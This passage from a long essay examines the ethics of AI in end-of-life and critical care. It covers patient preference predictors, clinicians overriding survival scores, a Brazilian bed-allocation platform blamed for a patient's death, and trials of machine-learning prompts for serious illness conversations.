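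She also worries about how a P4 would sound. A model trained on Marsh's emails might produce a first-person plea in Marsh's style, begging Claire to let her go or to keep her alive. Claire would probably find that very hard to set aside, even though the resemblance would show only that the model had learned how her mother wrote. Marchegiani notes that this is easy to avoid by having a second model put the answer into neutral language.

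### Changed minds and private messages

Alice's doubts about her church illustrate a general difficulty with predictors. They learn from the past, but illness can change what people will accept. Someone who has always said that dependence would be intolerable may adapt to it, and Marsh was glad afterwards that she had gone through chemotherapy. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives rely on old memories too, that directives may be many years old, and that a P4 could include messages from the last few weeks. Those messages are an advantage when the patient has seen little of her family. But they can't show how Marsh would feel after nine days on a ventilator, because she has never been able to write about it.

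If Marsh can still communicate a little, her present reactions also matter. Earp and colleagues say that staff should ask people who have lost capacity about their current attitudes, both as clues to what they used to want and because these attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right. A P4 trained only on data from before Marsh lost capacity would not take her current reactions into account. If she pulled away from the breathing tube every time she woke, the team would have to decide, without help from her emails, whether that was a wish, a reflex or delirium.

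A useful P4 would also need a lot of the patient's personal data. Earp and colleagues would ideally get permission from each person before she lost capacity. If that weren't possible, a surrogate might consent, or the developers might use only public posts. People often write public posts to impress others, but Earp and colleagues point out that patients planning their care can also say what they think their families or doctors want to hear. They add that a hospital could keep personal data in the building by running the model on its own computers.

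Running the software locally would keep Marsh's emails from a technology company, but not from Claire. Marchegiani mentions that a search for treatment preferences could reveal an affair or the patient's sexual orientation, and that the people the patient wrote to have privacy of their own. The retriever is worse for privacy than a P4 because it shows the exact words. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person, bound by confidentiality, could read the passages first. That person would gain some influence over the decision by choosing what the family sees, so the family should know that someone selected the passages.

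### How much power to give a prediction

Most people surveyed like the idea of a predictor. Refolo and colleagues describe a study of 1,169 respondents in which 78.9 per cent would want one to be part of the process if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent would not. In another study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. But "part of the process" could mean anything from a note in the file to a binding answer.

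The least risky way to use a predictor is to give its prediction to the surrogate as evidence. Suppose Claire is right 68 per cent of the time and a predictor 70 per cent, that their errors are unrelated, and that each one's accuracy is the same whichever answer is correct. They would agree in 57 per cent of cases. The table shows how often the predictor would be right, with two other levels of accuracy for comparison.

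| Accuracy of the predictor | Right when it agrees with the surrogate | Right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 41% |
| 70% | 83% | 52% |
| 85% | 92% | 73% |

A predictor that is 70 per cent accurate should reassure Claire considerably when it agrees with her. When it disagrees, each is almost equally likely to be right, so a hospital that let the predictor overrule her would do little better than a coin toss. Agreement is less reassuring if Claire and the software tend to make the same mistakes, which seems likely when the patient is unusual.

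The predictor would be more useful for settling a dispute between siblings than for correcting a single surrogate. If Marsh had two children who predicted her wishes equally well and they disagreed, their opinions would cancel out, and the predictor would be right 70 per cent of the time. It should not break a tie between Claire and the consultant. He thinks the treatment should stop, partly because of the life he foresees for Marsh, and he is not disagreeing with Claire about what Marsh would want, so a prediction of her wishes would resolve only part of their dispute.

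Biller-Andorno and colleagues, critics of the P4, argue that a system used to question surrogates or resolve their disputes should be demonstrably more accurate than the surrogates are. Earp and colleagues had said that it need only be somewhat more accurate to be useful, and they still think an equally accurate system might be worth having if it made the decision quicker or less distressing. Both positions are reasonable if the stricter standard applies to predictions that bind Claire and the looser one to predictions she can ignore.

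Making the prediction a default would give it more power than the table currently justifies. Even under Rid and Wendler's weak default, the prediction would determine treatment whenever the surrogate was too tired or unsure to object. Under their stricter version, she would need compelling reasons to object. Earp and colleagues prefer to make the P4 optional for families and keep people responsible for the decision, though they would presume that staff should use it if the patient is known to have wanted that.

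Patients without any surrogate have the most to gain, since the alternative is a decision by people who never knew them. One proposal that Funer and Hempeler describe goes much further and would give an "autonomy algorithm" the authority to decide when there is no legally authorised surrogate, even if the patient has family. The algorithm would estimate the chance of consent from medical records and social media. Its estimate would take priority over the judgment of a close daughter who lacked legal authorisation, and the accuracy figures don't support that ranking.

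### Authorising a predictor in advance

A patient could give a prediction more authority while she still has capacity. Ballantyne and Style suggest having a P4 draft an advance directive for the patient to approve or edit, an idea Earp and colleagues welcome. Milian and Bhattacharyya propose a similar P4-assisted living will. If Marsh had read a draft saying "no ventilation if I would need constant care", crossed that out and written "try for two weeks first", the result would have been her own instruction, and the prediction would only have given her a starting point. A draft might also lead a patient to accept a sentence she hasn't thought about, so a doctor or relative should go through it with her.

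She could instead authorise the model to answer questions that she had not foreseen. This would be more like appointing a person to decide for her. It partly meets Annoni's objection, because choosing who or what decides is an act of self-determination. Some people also care as much about how others reach a decision as about the result. A woman who wanted to spare her daughter the choice might reasonably prefer a fallible model. But she would have chosen only the method, so Funer and Hempeler's distinction between a choice and a prediction would still apply to the model's answers.

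For an authorisation like that, Marsh would have to specify which data the model could use, which decisions it could settle and whether Claire could overrule it. She should also see how it answers some sample cases, since otherwise she can't know what she is agreeing to. Developers replace language models often, and a new version might answer differently from the one she tested. The safest rule would be for her permission to cover only the version she tested, and to lapse if she did not renew it. Even then, her authorisation would make it more legitimate to rely on the prediction but would not improve the prediction's accuracy.

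### Children

Substituted judgment relies on what a person wanted when she could decide for herself, but a young child has never been able to. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) consider a version of the P4 that instead predicts what a child will later think of the decision.

The main example is based on a British case from 2008. In the example, Hannah is 12 and has had leukaemia since she was four. Chemotherapy damaged her heart, and without a transplant she will probably die within months. She understands this, refuses the transplant and says she won't change her mind. The real Hannah Jones later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad. A system that had predicted this might have given her doctors a reason to press her harder.

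Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that such a prediction can't serve as substituted judgment but might help adults decide what is in a child's best interests. They see the most promise for children who have some ability to decide but lack full capacity. For these children, adults already weigh how well the child understands the choice, how serious and permanent the consequences are, and what it would take to overrule her. They could also weigh a forecast of her later view, but it would not settle the matter, because some ethicists think young people have a right to make a decision they will regret. A young person with full capacity is usually entitled to make her own decision and might use a prediction in doing so, though courts have sometimes overridden a refusal of life-sustaining treatment.

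Predicting a future preference is harder than reconstructing an old one, because the decision can help to create the preference. If Hannah has the transplant, she may grow into an adult who is glad of it, but without it she will probably die before she can form an adult opinion. Any forecast of her later opinion therefore covers only the futures in which she survives, which favours treatment before anyone has considered the burden it would place on her. The developers would also have to choose which age to predict for, since Hannah might resent the transplant at 13, during months of hospital visits, and be grateful at 18.

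Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a possible design, a "digital life model", which would combine a person's present values with evidence of how similar people's views changed in comparable situations. The model would need records of what those people expected to feel and what they later felt. Very few such records may exist for a rare operation on a 12-year-old, and they would not include young people who refused it and died.

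A newborn baby has no values for software to model, and neither do some adults who have never had capacity. Software could predict what most people would want in their position, or what their parents would choose, but it would have no evidence of what these patients want. Doctors and families already decide such cases by judging what is in the patient's best interests, and labelling a prediction as the baby's preference would only hide the fact that the judgement was someone else's.

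## Do clinicians keep the decision?

A prediction of Marsh's wishes could weaken Claire's position without removing her rights. A forecast or a score could also weaken the doctors' position, even if hospital policy always leaves the decision to them.

### A right that is costly to use

Suppose the doctor on duty is the colleague who puts Marsh's chance at one in four, and he wants a seven-day trial. The hospital's system estimates her chance at 8 per cent, and any score below 10 adds "comfort care" to the day's draft plan. He can change the plan, but he has to write a reason, and he has seventeen other patients to see before noon. The nurses and junior doctors saw the score before he arrived. He still has the authority to decide, but changing the plan takes time and some nerve.

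Fear of blame also discourages him from overriding the system. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he is right and the system is wrong. If he follows the system and it is wrong, he has made the same mistake anyone would have made. A mistake made by overriding it would be his alone, and we can assume it would hurt him three times as much. The expected harm to him is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if he overrides and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if he follows. He would have to be more than 75 per cent sure for overriding to be in his own interest. If the two mistakes are equally bad for Marsh, she is better off if he overrides whenever he is more than 50 per cent sure.

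Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens warned of this kind of defensive decision in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020). Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues call the result "decision substitution" in *Automation complacency* (2025). They argue that a vendor may sell a tool as support while busy clinicians use it in place of their own assessment. They count it as substitution if nobody could check a recommendation in the time available on a ward, however the product is labelled.

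Asking staff won't reveal whether this has happened. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised study in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were linked to misleading output. In interviews, the clinicians denied being misled by it.

### When doctor and system disagree

Grote and Berens compare the doctor's position to the philosophical puzzle of what to do when someone as competent as you reaches a different conclusion. Some philosophers say you should move towards the other person's view, while others say you may keep your own if you reasoned well. With a colleague, the doctor can ask for reasons and may discover that one of them missed something. He can't do this with an opaque system, so he has to rely on its track record, which describes patients in general and may not fit Marsh.

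The case for deferring to the AI is strong when the question is how likely Marsh is to survive, rather than whether that chance is worth taking. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, described the standard exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but doesn't account for the leg he broke this morning. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl later wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust that experts who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many.

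Doctors can use probability as a rough test of whether a patient is a real exception to the system's estimate. Suppose a well-calibrated system gives Marsh a 10 per cent chance of recovery, which is odds of 1 to 9. After the day's data went into the system, a nurse saw her squeeze a hand when asked. Suppose also that, among otherwise identical patients, 40 per cent of those who recover can do this by day nine, compared with 5 per cent of those who don't. The sign is eight times as common among those who recover, so the odds become 8 to 9, or 47 per cent. If the doctor instead has only a feeling that she is a fighter, and doctors have that feeling for 50 per cent of the patients who recover and 40 per cent of the others, the odds become 1.25 to 9, or 12 per cent. For a patient whose threshold for continuing treatment is 20 per cent, only the squeeze would change the decision.

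The doctor also has to check that the system hasn't already counted his evidence. If the nurse had recorded a better coma score because of that same squeeze, the 10 per cent figure would already reflect it.

A hospital could record the reasons for exceptions to learn which ones to trust. The next table covers 1,000 hypothetical yes-or-no forecasts that could be checked later. The doctors are right in 800 and the system in 900.

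| Cases | Number | Doctor right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 780 | 740 | 740 |
| They disagree, and the doctor cites a fact missing from the record | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| They disagree, and the doctor cites nothing new | 170 | 20 | 150 |

If the doctors override only when they can name a missing fact, the hospital gets 740 + 40 + 150 = 930 right, more than the doctors or the system would get alone. So although requiring a written reason discourages overriding, it is also the best way to find out when overriding helps. But a hospital can't collect this evidence evenly for life-sustaining treatment. If a doctor continues treatment despite a poor forecast, everyone sees how the patient does, but if he stops treatment despite a good one, she dies, which makes his judgement look correct even if it was wrong.

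Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a rule for such conflicts in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022). The system gives a second opinion on every case. If it agrees with the doctor in charge, the doctor goes ahead, and if it disagrees, another human doctor gives an opinion. In the imagined hospital, colleagues would review 220 cases instead of 1,000.

Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand objected in a reply, *Agree to disagree* (2022), that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. In the table, the doctor and the system agree on the wrong answer 40 times, and under Kempt and Nagel's rule nobody would review those cases. The number would be higher if the doctors saw the system's answer before forming their own, because some doctors would copy it. For a decision as final as withdrawing treatment, Jongsma and Sand have the better argument, and a hospital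 could ask for a second human opinion every time.

In *"I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor"* (2022), Kempt and Nagel, now writing with Jan-Christoph Heilinger, worried that a diagnostic system could shift the burden of proof onto the physician, who would have to defend an ordinary clinical judgement because the system disagreed. A second doctor relieves that burden only by forming a view before seeing the system's score. Otherwise, the physician on duty may have to defend the judgement against a second opinion that also comes from the system.

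### A death in Minas Gerais

In June 2026, a 32-year-old woman died in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais after waiting about five days for an intensive care bed, and her family blamed the software that ranks patients for beds. The fullest account in English, Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed*, relies on a report by the Brazilian news programme MG1.

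Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina went into hospital on 2 June with what doctors believed were gallstones. She got worse quickly in the small town of São João Nepomuceno, so a transfer to intensive care was requested. Her family went to court to speed up the transfer. She eventually reached a unit about 300 kilometres away and died within hours, though IBTimes UK reports that she died without getting a bed.

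Her twin sister, the lawyer Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, says the state's new platform, Core-MG, scored Molina too low. She told MG1 that Molina's condition deserved a 10, but that the platform did not allow a score above 6.8. In the longer interview quoted in Wilkins's *Woman's Death Blamed on Hospital's AI System*, Furtado says patients with scores of 6.9 or 8 moved ahead of her sister, whose score would not rise as new test results came in. She also says "doctors lost the autonomy to decide if a patient is very seriously ill".

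The state health department replied that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria for managing care or finding beds. It said that staff had registered Molina immediately, and that the choice of bed depends on the patient's clinical needs as well as distance. The department did not say, as reported, whether 6.8 was the right score. No one has established that an earlier transfer would have saved Molina. The recorded cause of death is septic shock, and her family says doctors are still investigating whether something else, such as botulism, contributed.

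### What the software does

Press reports call Core-MG an AI system, but the state's own descriptions don't make clear whether AI produced the score. In October 2025, the state's news agency, Agência Minas, quoted the health secretary as saying that AI would speed up the search for a suitable bed by filtering and matching data faster (*Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*). He didn't mention severity scores. After the launch on 19 May 2026, the agency reported that hospitals fill in compulsory fields, which the platform uses with a set of care protocols to generate indicators of clinical priority (*Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*). That announcement doesn't mention AI.

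Indicators of this kind may come from a fixed table of points, as in an ordinary triage scale, or from a model trained on past patients. The platform's developer, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, has in its archive a thesis about a priority score for beds in that state during the pandemic, *Os impactos do Escore Unificado de Priorização (EUP) na regulação do acesso* (Veras, 2024). Minas Gerais has not said in its announcements whether Core-MG uses that score. A patient stuck at 6.8 would wait just as long under a points table as under a trained model, but the difference would matter to an investigator. An investigator could recalculate a points-based score by hand from Molina's entries, but would need the exact version of a trained model to reproduce its score.

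A doctor is supposed to check the score. According to Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, the software first classifies each request, and regulating doctors, who work in the bed service and don't treat the patient, then reassess it. If this happened in Molina's case, a doctor left the 6.8 in place.

The volume of requests makes the quality of that check uncertain. The platform received about 4,500 a day in its first month. If each took five minutes, reviewing every request once would take 375 hours a day, or about sixteen doctors on duty at all times, not counting repeat reviews of patients who were getting worse. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) reports that the deputy health secretary, Poliana Lopes, acknowledged at a state legislature hearing on 1 July that staff with only secondary-level qualifications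 had done some regulation work. She said this was not the department's current model.

Bedside doctors in Minas Gerais did not control intensive care beds before Core-MG either, which also qualifies Furtado's remark about lost autonomy. Under the previous platform, SUSFácil, regulating doctors in 13 regional centres read patients' details and chose where to send each patient. Rules from the state health department (SES-MG, 2023) already made the regulation system responsible for setting priorities for access. Hospitals made 79,143 requests for intensive care in 2023, according to Agência Minas' *Central que salva vidas*.

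Patients also died waiting for transfers at that time. *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização* (2026) reports that a woman with acute leukaemia entered an emergency unit in Juiz de Fora in October 2022 and died there, although a judge had ordered her urgent transfer. A state court has confirmed damages of R$140,000 for her four children, but the authorities can still appeal.

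The way a bedside doctor persuades the person who allocates the bed may have changed. Under either platform, the doctor had to describe the patient to someone far away. If that person now starts from a number, the doctor also has to argue against the number, which may not reflect an alarming sign that fits none of the compulsory fields.

The state says that the new platform saves lives, and Agência Minas reports that deaths fell by 36 per cent in the first month from the same period a year earlier, while daily requests rose from about 2,500 to 4,500. This compares only one month from each year, and records were kept differently in the two periods. At the July hearing, the prosecutor Josely Ramos Pontes said that her office could not see some indicators, including the number of patients who died waiting for a bed. Juiz de Fora's health secretary, quoted in *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre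 Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026), said that more than 700 patients had reached the city outside the usual channels. Deaths among such patients may not appear in the platform's figures.

Records could settle much of the family's complaint by showing what staff entered and when, whether the score changed, who reviewed it, which beds were free, and who received them. They might show that the rule failed to reflect how dangerous the illness was, that a hospital uploaded results late, or that no suitable bed existed. Each finding would place the fault differently, and the published accounts don't show which is true.

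### Who writes the scoring rule

Whichever explanation is right, bedside doctors and regulating doctors in Minas Gerais had to use a scale that others had designed. Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating doctor who used to coordinate SUSFácil in the Belo Horizonte region, told the hearing that regulating doctors took no part in developing the new platform and received too little training before it started. They could still reassess a patient, but had no say in how many points the scale gave for falling blood pressure.

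A small change to such a rule can affect far more patients than any one doctor sees. Suppose two patients need the last bed, one with failing lungs and the other with failing kidneys, and each gets 7 points for the failing organ. If the authority adds 0.2 points for each day of waiting, the patient who has waited longer goes first. If it instead subtracts 0.3 for each decade of age, the younger patient does. Either choice changes the order for everyone in the queue without any doctor changing a diagnosis, and it builds the authority's judgement about fairness into a score that looks like a clinical measurement.

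People who object to a rule have to challenge it through an institution. Estado de Minas (2026) reports that in May a judge suspended the rollout at the request of prosecutors, who said that the state was replacing the old platform too abruptly and had commissioned the new one without proper competition. The new platform was still handling requests in June. Juiz de Fora sued on 9 June, complaining among other things that patients were going to distant cities where their families could not easily visit. Courts, prosecutors and legislators can force a health authority to defend its rule, but they work too slowly to help a patient who has only five days.

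Hospitals and vendors gain authority in the same way on a smaller scale. A hospital that sets the cut-off for "comfort care" at a 10 per cent chance of survival has decided when survival is too unlikely to pursue. If it keeps the cut-off that came with the software, the vendor has made that decision, probably without knowing anything about the hospital's patients. A later software update could change the cut-off without any doctor discussing it.

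An insurer can leave a doctor's decision in place and still change the patient's care by refusing to pay for it. Janhonen and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which families allege that an algorithm helped the American insurer UnitedHealthcare cut off nursing and rehabilitation after serious illness. One patient, Dale Tetzloff, was recovering from a stroke. According to the complaint, his doctors recommended at least 100 days in a nursing facility, but the insurer stopped paying after 20. The company says that the tool, nH Predict, only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, without deciding whether they were true.

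In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the news site STAT that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set a target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that allows a margin of less than five hours. Such a target could turn a guide into something closer to a rule, because it leaves staff little room for judgement even if the company's written policy gives them plenty. The dispute concerns care after a hospital stay, and an insurer that stopped paying for a ventilator would face much stronger resistance. But a hospital manager could set a similar target for how often doctors depart from a survival score.

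### Do doctors lose the skill to disagree?

Doctors can use their right to override an AI system only if they can still assess patients without it. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade comes from bowel examinations. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

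The doctors may have come to depend on the highlighting, but the study was not randomised, so the fall could have other causes. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the fall. Patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from those examined earlier. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months, and then tested all of them without it, would give clearer evidence.

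The finding applies only loosely to Marsh's case. Spotting a growth is a quick visual task that a doctor repeats many times a week. Deciding whether to continue life support takes days, involves several people and draws on conversations with the family, and no comparable study has shown that doctors get worse at it after using AI. Reading scans and EEGs is the part most like colonoscopy, and software could take over the first look.

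Experience may not protect doctors much from complacency, which Janhonen and colleagues describe as partly learned carelessness, as common in experts as in beginners. Trainees who have seen a survival score for every patient since qualifying may never have had to make a forecast alone. A hospital could ask doctors to write down their own estimate for some patients before the score appears, which would keep them in practice and show whether their accuracy was slipping.

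The worry also depends on doctors having a good skill to lose. If their forecasts near the end of life are often inaccurate, as Prince and colleagues say, then a more accurate tool may be worth some loss of practice. Doctors would still need enough skill to notice when the tool had gone wrong.

### Variation that nobody can defend

Supporters of these systems argue that they can strengthen clinicians' judgement, which is less consistent without aid than doctors like to think. Marsh's team proposes stopping when the consultant is on duty but may propose a trial when his colleague is, even though Claire's illness and wishes are the same. A display showing that the two doctors have read the same scans differently would give them a reason to talk before either spoke to Claire. If they then overrode the system for reasons they could defend to each other, their decision would carry more authority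 than one based on a private hunch.

Janhonen and colleagues, who mostly warn about complacency, cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both the process of care and patients' outcomes. Those trials covered many kinds of medicine, so they are evidence that such tools can work, but not that the tools improve decisions about life support.

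A similar defence applies to Core-MG. According to Agência Minas, each region of the state used to regulate beds in its own way, and the new process is more uniform. Equally sick patients should have the same chance of a bed, whichever region they live in and however persuasive their doctors are on the telephone. Restoring bedside doctors' full influence would also favour patients with the most persistent doctors over those whose doctors had no time to call.

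But a statewide score that underrates a certain kind of illness does so in all 853 municipalities, so no region is left to compare it with. If one of the 13 old regional centres had made that mistake, the other 12 might not have, and the difference could have alerted somebody.

Some variation in treatment is also justified. Two patients with the same scans may get different treatment because only one would accept dependence. To find unjustified variation, a hospital could give several doctors the same record and the same account of the patient's wishes, and ask each for a forecast and a plan before they see any score. If their forecasts differ, better data or a good model may reduce the disagreement. If only their plans differ, averaging their views would decide how much a small chance of recovery is worth to Marsh without anyone asking Claire.

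## Do patients and families gain or lose a say?

Claire may meet the consultant only after the team has seen a forecast, a ranking and a draft plan, all made without her. But a forecast can also bring a patient into the decision sooner if it prompts a doctor to ask what she wants while she can still answer.

### Values inside a ranking

In the 2010s, IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted a cancer patient's possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained it, and it ranked the options by disease-free survival. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), McDougall objected that a system like this sets the goal of treatment before the patient has said anything. Someone who cares most about avoiding pain gets the same list as someone who wants to live as long as possible. The screen also doesn't show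 that the ranking reflects a value judgment, so doctor and patient may mistake it for a medical finding.

McDougall describes Watson's aim as maximising lifespan, but Watson ranks treatments by disease-free survival, which usually means time alive without the cancer coming back. A drug can extend that time without extending life, so even a patient who wanted to live as long as possible might have wanted a different ranking.

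One reply is that a ranking is only advice, since the doctor can show the patient the whole list, explain the side effects and agree on an amber option. McDougall answers that the patient's values should have shaped the order from the start, whereas here the patient is reacting to an order somebody else has set. The strength of this objection depends on how much the order influences people. It influenced physicians in the sepsis experiment, and a frightened patient probably finds it harder than they did to ask for an option marked amber.

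Doctors without software also often fail to ask patients about their values, as McDougall accepts. But a patient who feels unheard by one doctor can try another, and that won't help if the problem is the priorities built into a system that hundreds of hospitals use. The VALUEPRISM results raised the same worry about language models.

### Fewer months, more of them at home

McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" software, which ranks treatments by each patient's own priorities. Daniel Reyes, an invented 68-year-old patient, has advanced cancer and can decide for himself. The table shows the average outcome he can expect from each of three treatments.

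| Treatment | Months alive | Good months at home | Months in hospital or very ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong chemotherapy | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Milder drug | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Comfort care only | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

A system that ranks treatments by survival puts strong chemotherapy first and comfort care last. With a value-flexible system, Reyes would first state what he wants from treatment. If he says he wants to be at home, he would then rate how much a month in hospital is worth to him compared with a good month at home. His rating, w, is 1 if the two are worth the same and 0 if the month in hospital is worth nothing. Each treatment's score is its good months at home plus w times its other months.

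Reyes answers 0.1, so chemotherapy is now worth 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.9 good months, the milder drug 8.3 and comfort care 6.55. Chemotherapy has gone from first place to last, although the medical evidence is the same. His answer doesn't need to be precise, because the milder drug beats chemotherapy whenever w is below 0.5. Comfort care would come first only if w were below −0.6, which would mean that he found the bad months considerably worse than not being alive.

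The system should also ask about particular events. If his daughter is getting married in ten months, average survival matters less to him than his chance of being alive and well enough to attend, and that could make chemotherapy the best option again. The system should repeat its questions because people adapt. Rebecca Brendel, director of Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, says in Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it.

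Even a flexible system lets Reyes express only the priorities its designers thought to ask about. Clinical trials often report survival but not days at home, so somebody may have to guess the figures that matter most to him.

There is little evidence yet on whether such designs help. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI in decisions that patients and clinicians make together. It classifies 30 of 78 studies as conceptual and only 6 as experiments, though its abstract counts 66 studies in all. It lists neglect of patients' preferences among the main risks, and help in matching recommendations to a patient's values among the main benefits. Whether a hospital sees that risk or that benefit depends largely on what the software is designed to ask.

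### Forecasts that start a conversation

Most people with cancer die without a documented conversation about what they understand of their illness, what they hope for and what they would accept. One reason is that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months.

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of a system that used a model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Nine cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania started using the system in random order. Every week, clinicians received a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, all at least 10 per cent, and an email comparing their number of serious illness conversations with their colleagues'. They also got a text reminder on the morning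 of each listed visit, unless they had opted out. Conversations rose from 3.6 to 15.2 per cent of visits by high-risk patients.

Manz, Zhang and colleagues followed the clinics for 40 weeks in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (2023) and found that the effect lasted. The rate of these conversations rose from 3.4 to 13.5 per cent. Among patients who died, the share given cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4 to 7.5 per cent. Hospital deaths, intensive care in the last month and hospice use did not change significantly.

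The size of the fall in late treatment is uncertain. The odds were 75 per cent lower after statistical adjustment, but the reduction in the raw figures was only about 30 per cent. Of the 1,417 patients who died, the model had never flagged 622 as high-risk. More than four in five high-risk visits still had no recorded conversation.

Adding more prompts achieved little. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) kept the text reminders for everyone and tested two additions among 4,450 patients. Some clinicians saw how they compared with their peers, and some patients received a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation. Neither addition helped alone. With both, 14.1 per cent of patients had a recorded conversation within six months, compared with 11.2 per cent with reminders only. That difference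 barely reached statistical significance, and aggressive treatment near death did not change significantly.

The patients' answers to that questionnaire complicate this approach. Of those who replied, 88 per cent wanted to know "all the details" and 62 per cent would go through "everything" if it might help them live longer. Researchers usually count less treatment near death as a success, but for a patient who wanted everything, less treatment could mean that her doctor had talked her out of it. The outcome measure therefore contains an unstated value judgment, much as Watson's ranking did. A better trial would record what each patient wanted and check whether she received it.

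In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave patients a more direct part in the decision. In their trial of 562 people with advanced cancer in Tennessee, software scored each patient's need for palliative care with a points system based on guidelines, not a trained mortality model. Unless the doctor objected within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment. Doctors allowed 265 of 296 referrals, and 166 of those patients accepted. The default therefore overcame doctors' inertia while leaving patients free to refuse, and more than a third of those referred did.

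In that trial, 44 per cent of patients in the intervention group saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8 per cent under usual care. Among those who died, 6.5 per cent received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1 per cent under usual care. But patients' quality of life and their sense of being heard and understood did not improve. Only 78 people answered the surveys after 24 weeks, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

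### Prompts in intensive care

The trial in *Nudging Clinicians to Promote Serious Illness Communication for Critically Ill Patients* covered 3,500 hospital stays in 17 intensive care units. Its patients were much more like Marsh, with chronic serious illness and on ventilators, according to Penn DBEI, the University of Pennsylvania's biostatistics department. Without using a prediction model, the electronic record prompted doctors to write down how well they expected the patient to function in six months, or to state whether they had offered comfort-focused treatment and, if not, why not. Some doctors got both prompts.

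The prompts did not achieve their main aim of shortening hospital stays. CAPC's *Clinical Trial Evaluates Electronic Nudges to Improve ICU Clinicians' Serious Illness Communication* reports that the question about comfort care raised discharges to hospice from 7.3 to 10.9 per cent, without a significant effect on mortality. Orders for comfort care also came about a day earlier, after 3.6 days instead of 4.5.

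A sceptical account, PulmCCM's *Atrium Health and UPenn test pressuring doctors to offer more comfort care*, describes the prompts as pressure on doctors, who left about a quarter of the forms incomplete. The criticism has some force because doctors had to justify not offering comfort care but not failing to offer a time-limited trial. An earlier conversation could give Claire more time to think or push her sooner towards stopping treatment, depending on how the consultant put it. A fairer form would include a question about whether the team had discussed each reasonable option.

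Alerts to clinicians don't always change patients' care. In three Queensland hospitals, researchers notified clinical teams about 4,268 older patients at risk of dying and of receiving treatment that would not benefit them. *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* found no reduction in intensive care admissions.

Poco, Shah and Malhotra (2026) pooled studies of prompts to clinicians, most of which used simple reminders, in *Enhancing goals of care discussions*. In randomised trials, prompts multiplied the odds of a recorded discussion by 2.2, which would raise a rate of 10 per cent to about 20. None of the 16 randomised trials had a low risk of bias. Only two of the 51 studies measured the quality of communication, and both found an improvement. A recorded discussion is weak evidence that the patient gained a say, because a doctor can fill in a template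 without listening.

### When the software asks the questions

Doctors in emergency departments have little time for conversations about serious illness, so researchers in Boston tested a language model that could do part of the task (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*). The model talked to patients through a tablet for about five minutes. It asked what a good day looked like, what they understood about their medical problems and what mattered most in their future care. It also asked whether they had told those closest to them what care they would accept, and what would matter most if time became short.

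The developers trained the model on 500 synthetic conversations and ran it on local equipment to protect privacy. They instructed it never to give a diagnosis, a prognosis or treatment advice, and to refer medical questions to a clinician.

Of the 55 patients, all of whom had the capacity to consent, 49 completed the conversation and 52 rated it completely respectful. On a five-point scale of feeling heard and understood, they gave the system 4.25 and their doctors 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few patients, that doesn't show the two were equally good. The study also had no comparison group, research staff stayed in the room, and 35 patients qualified by age alone rather than serious illness.

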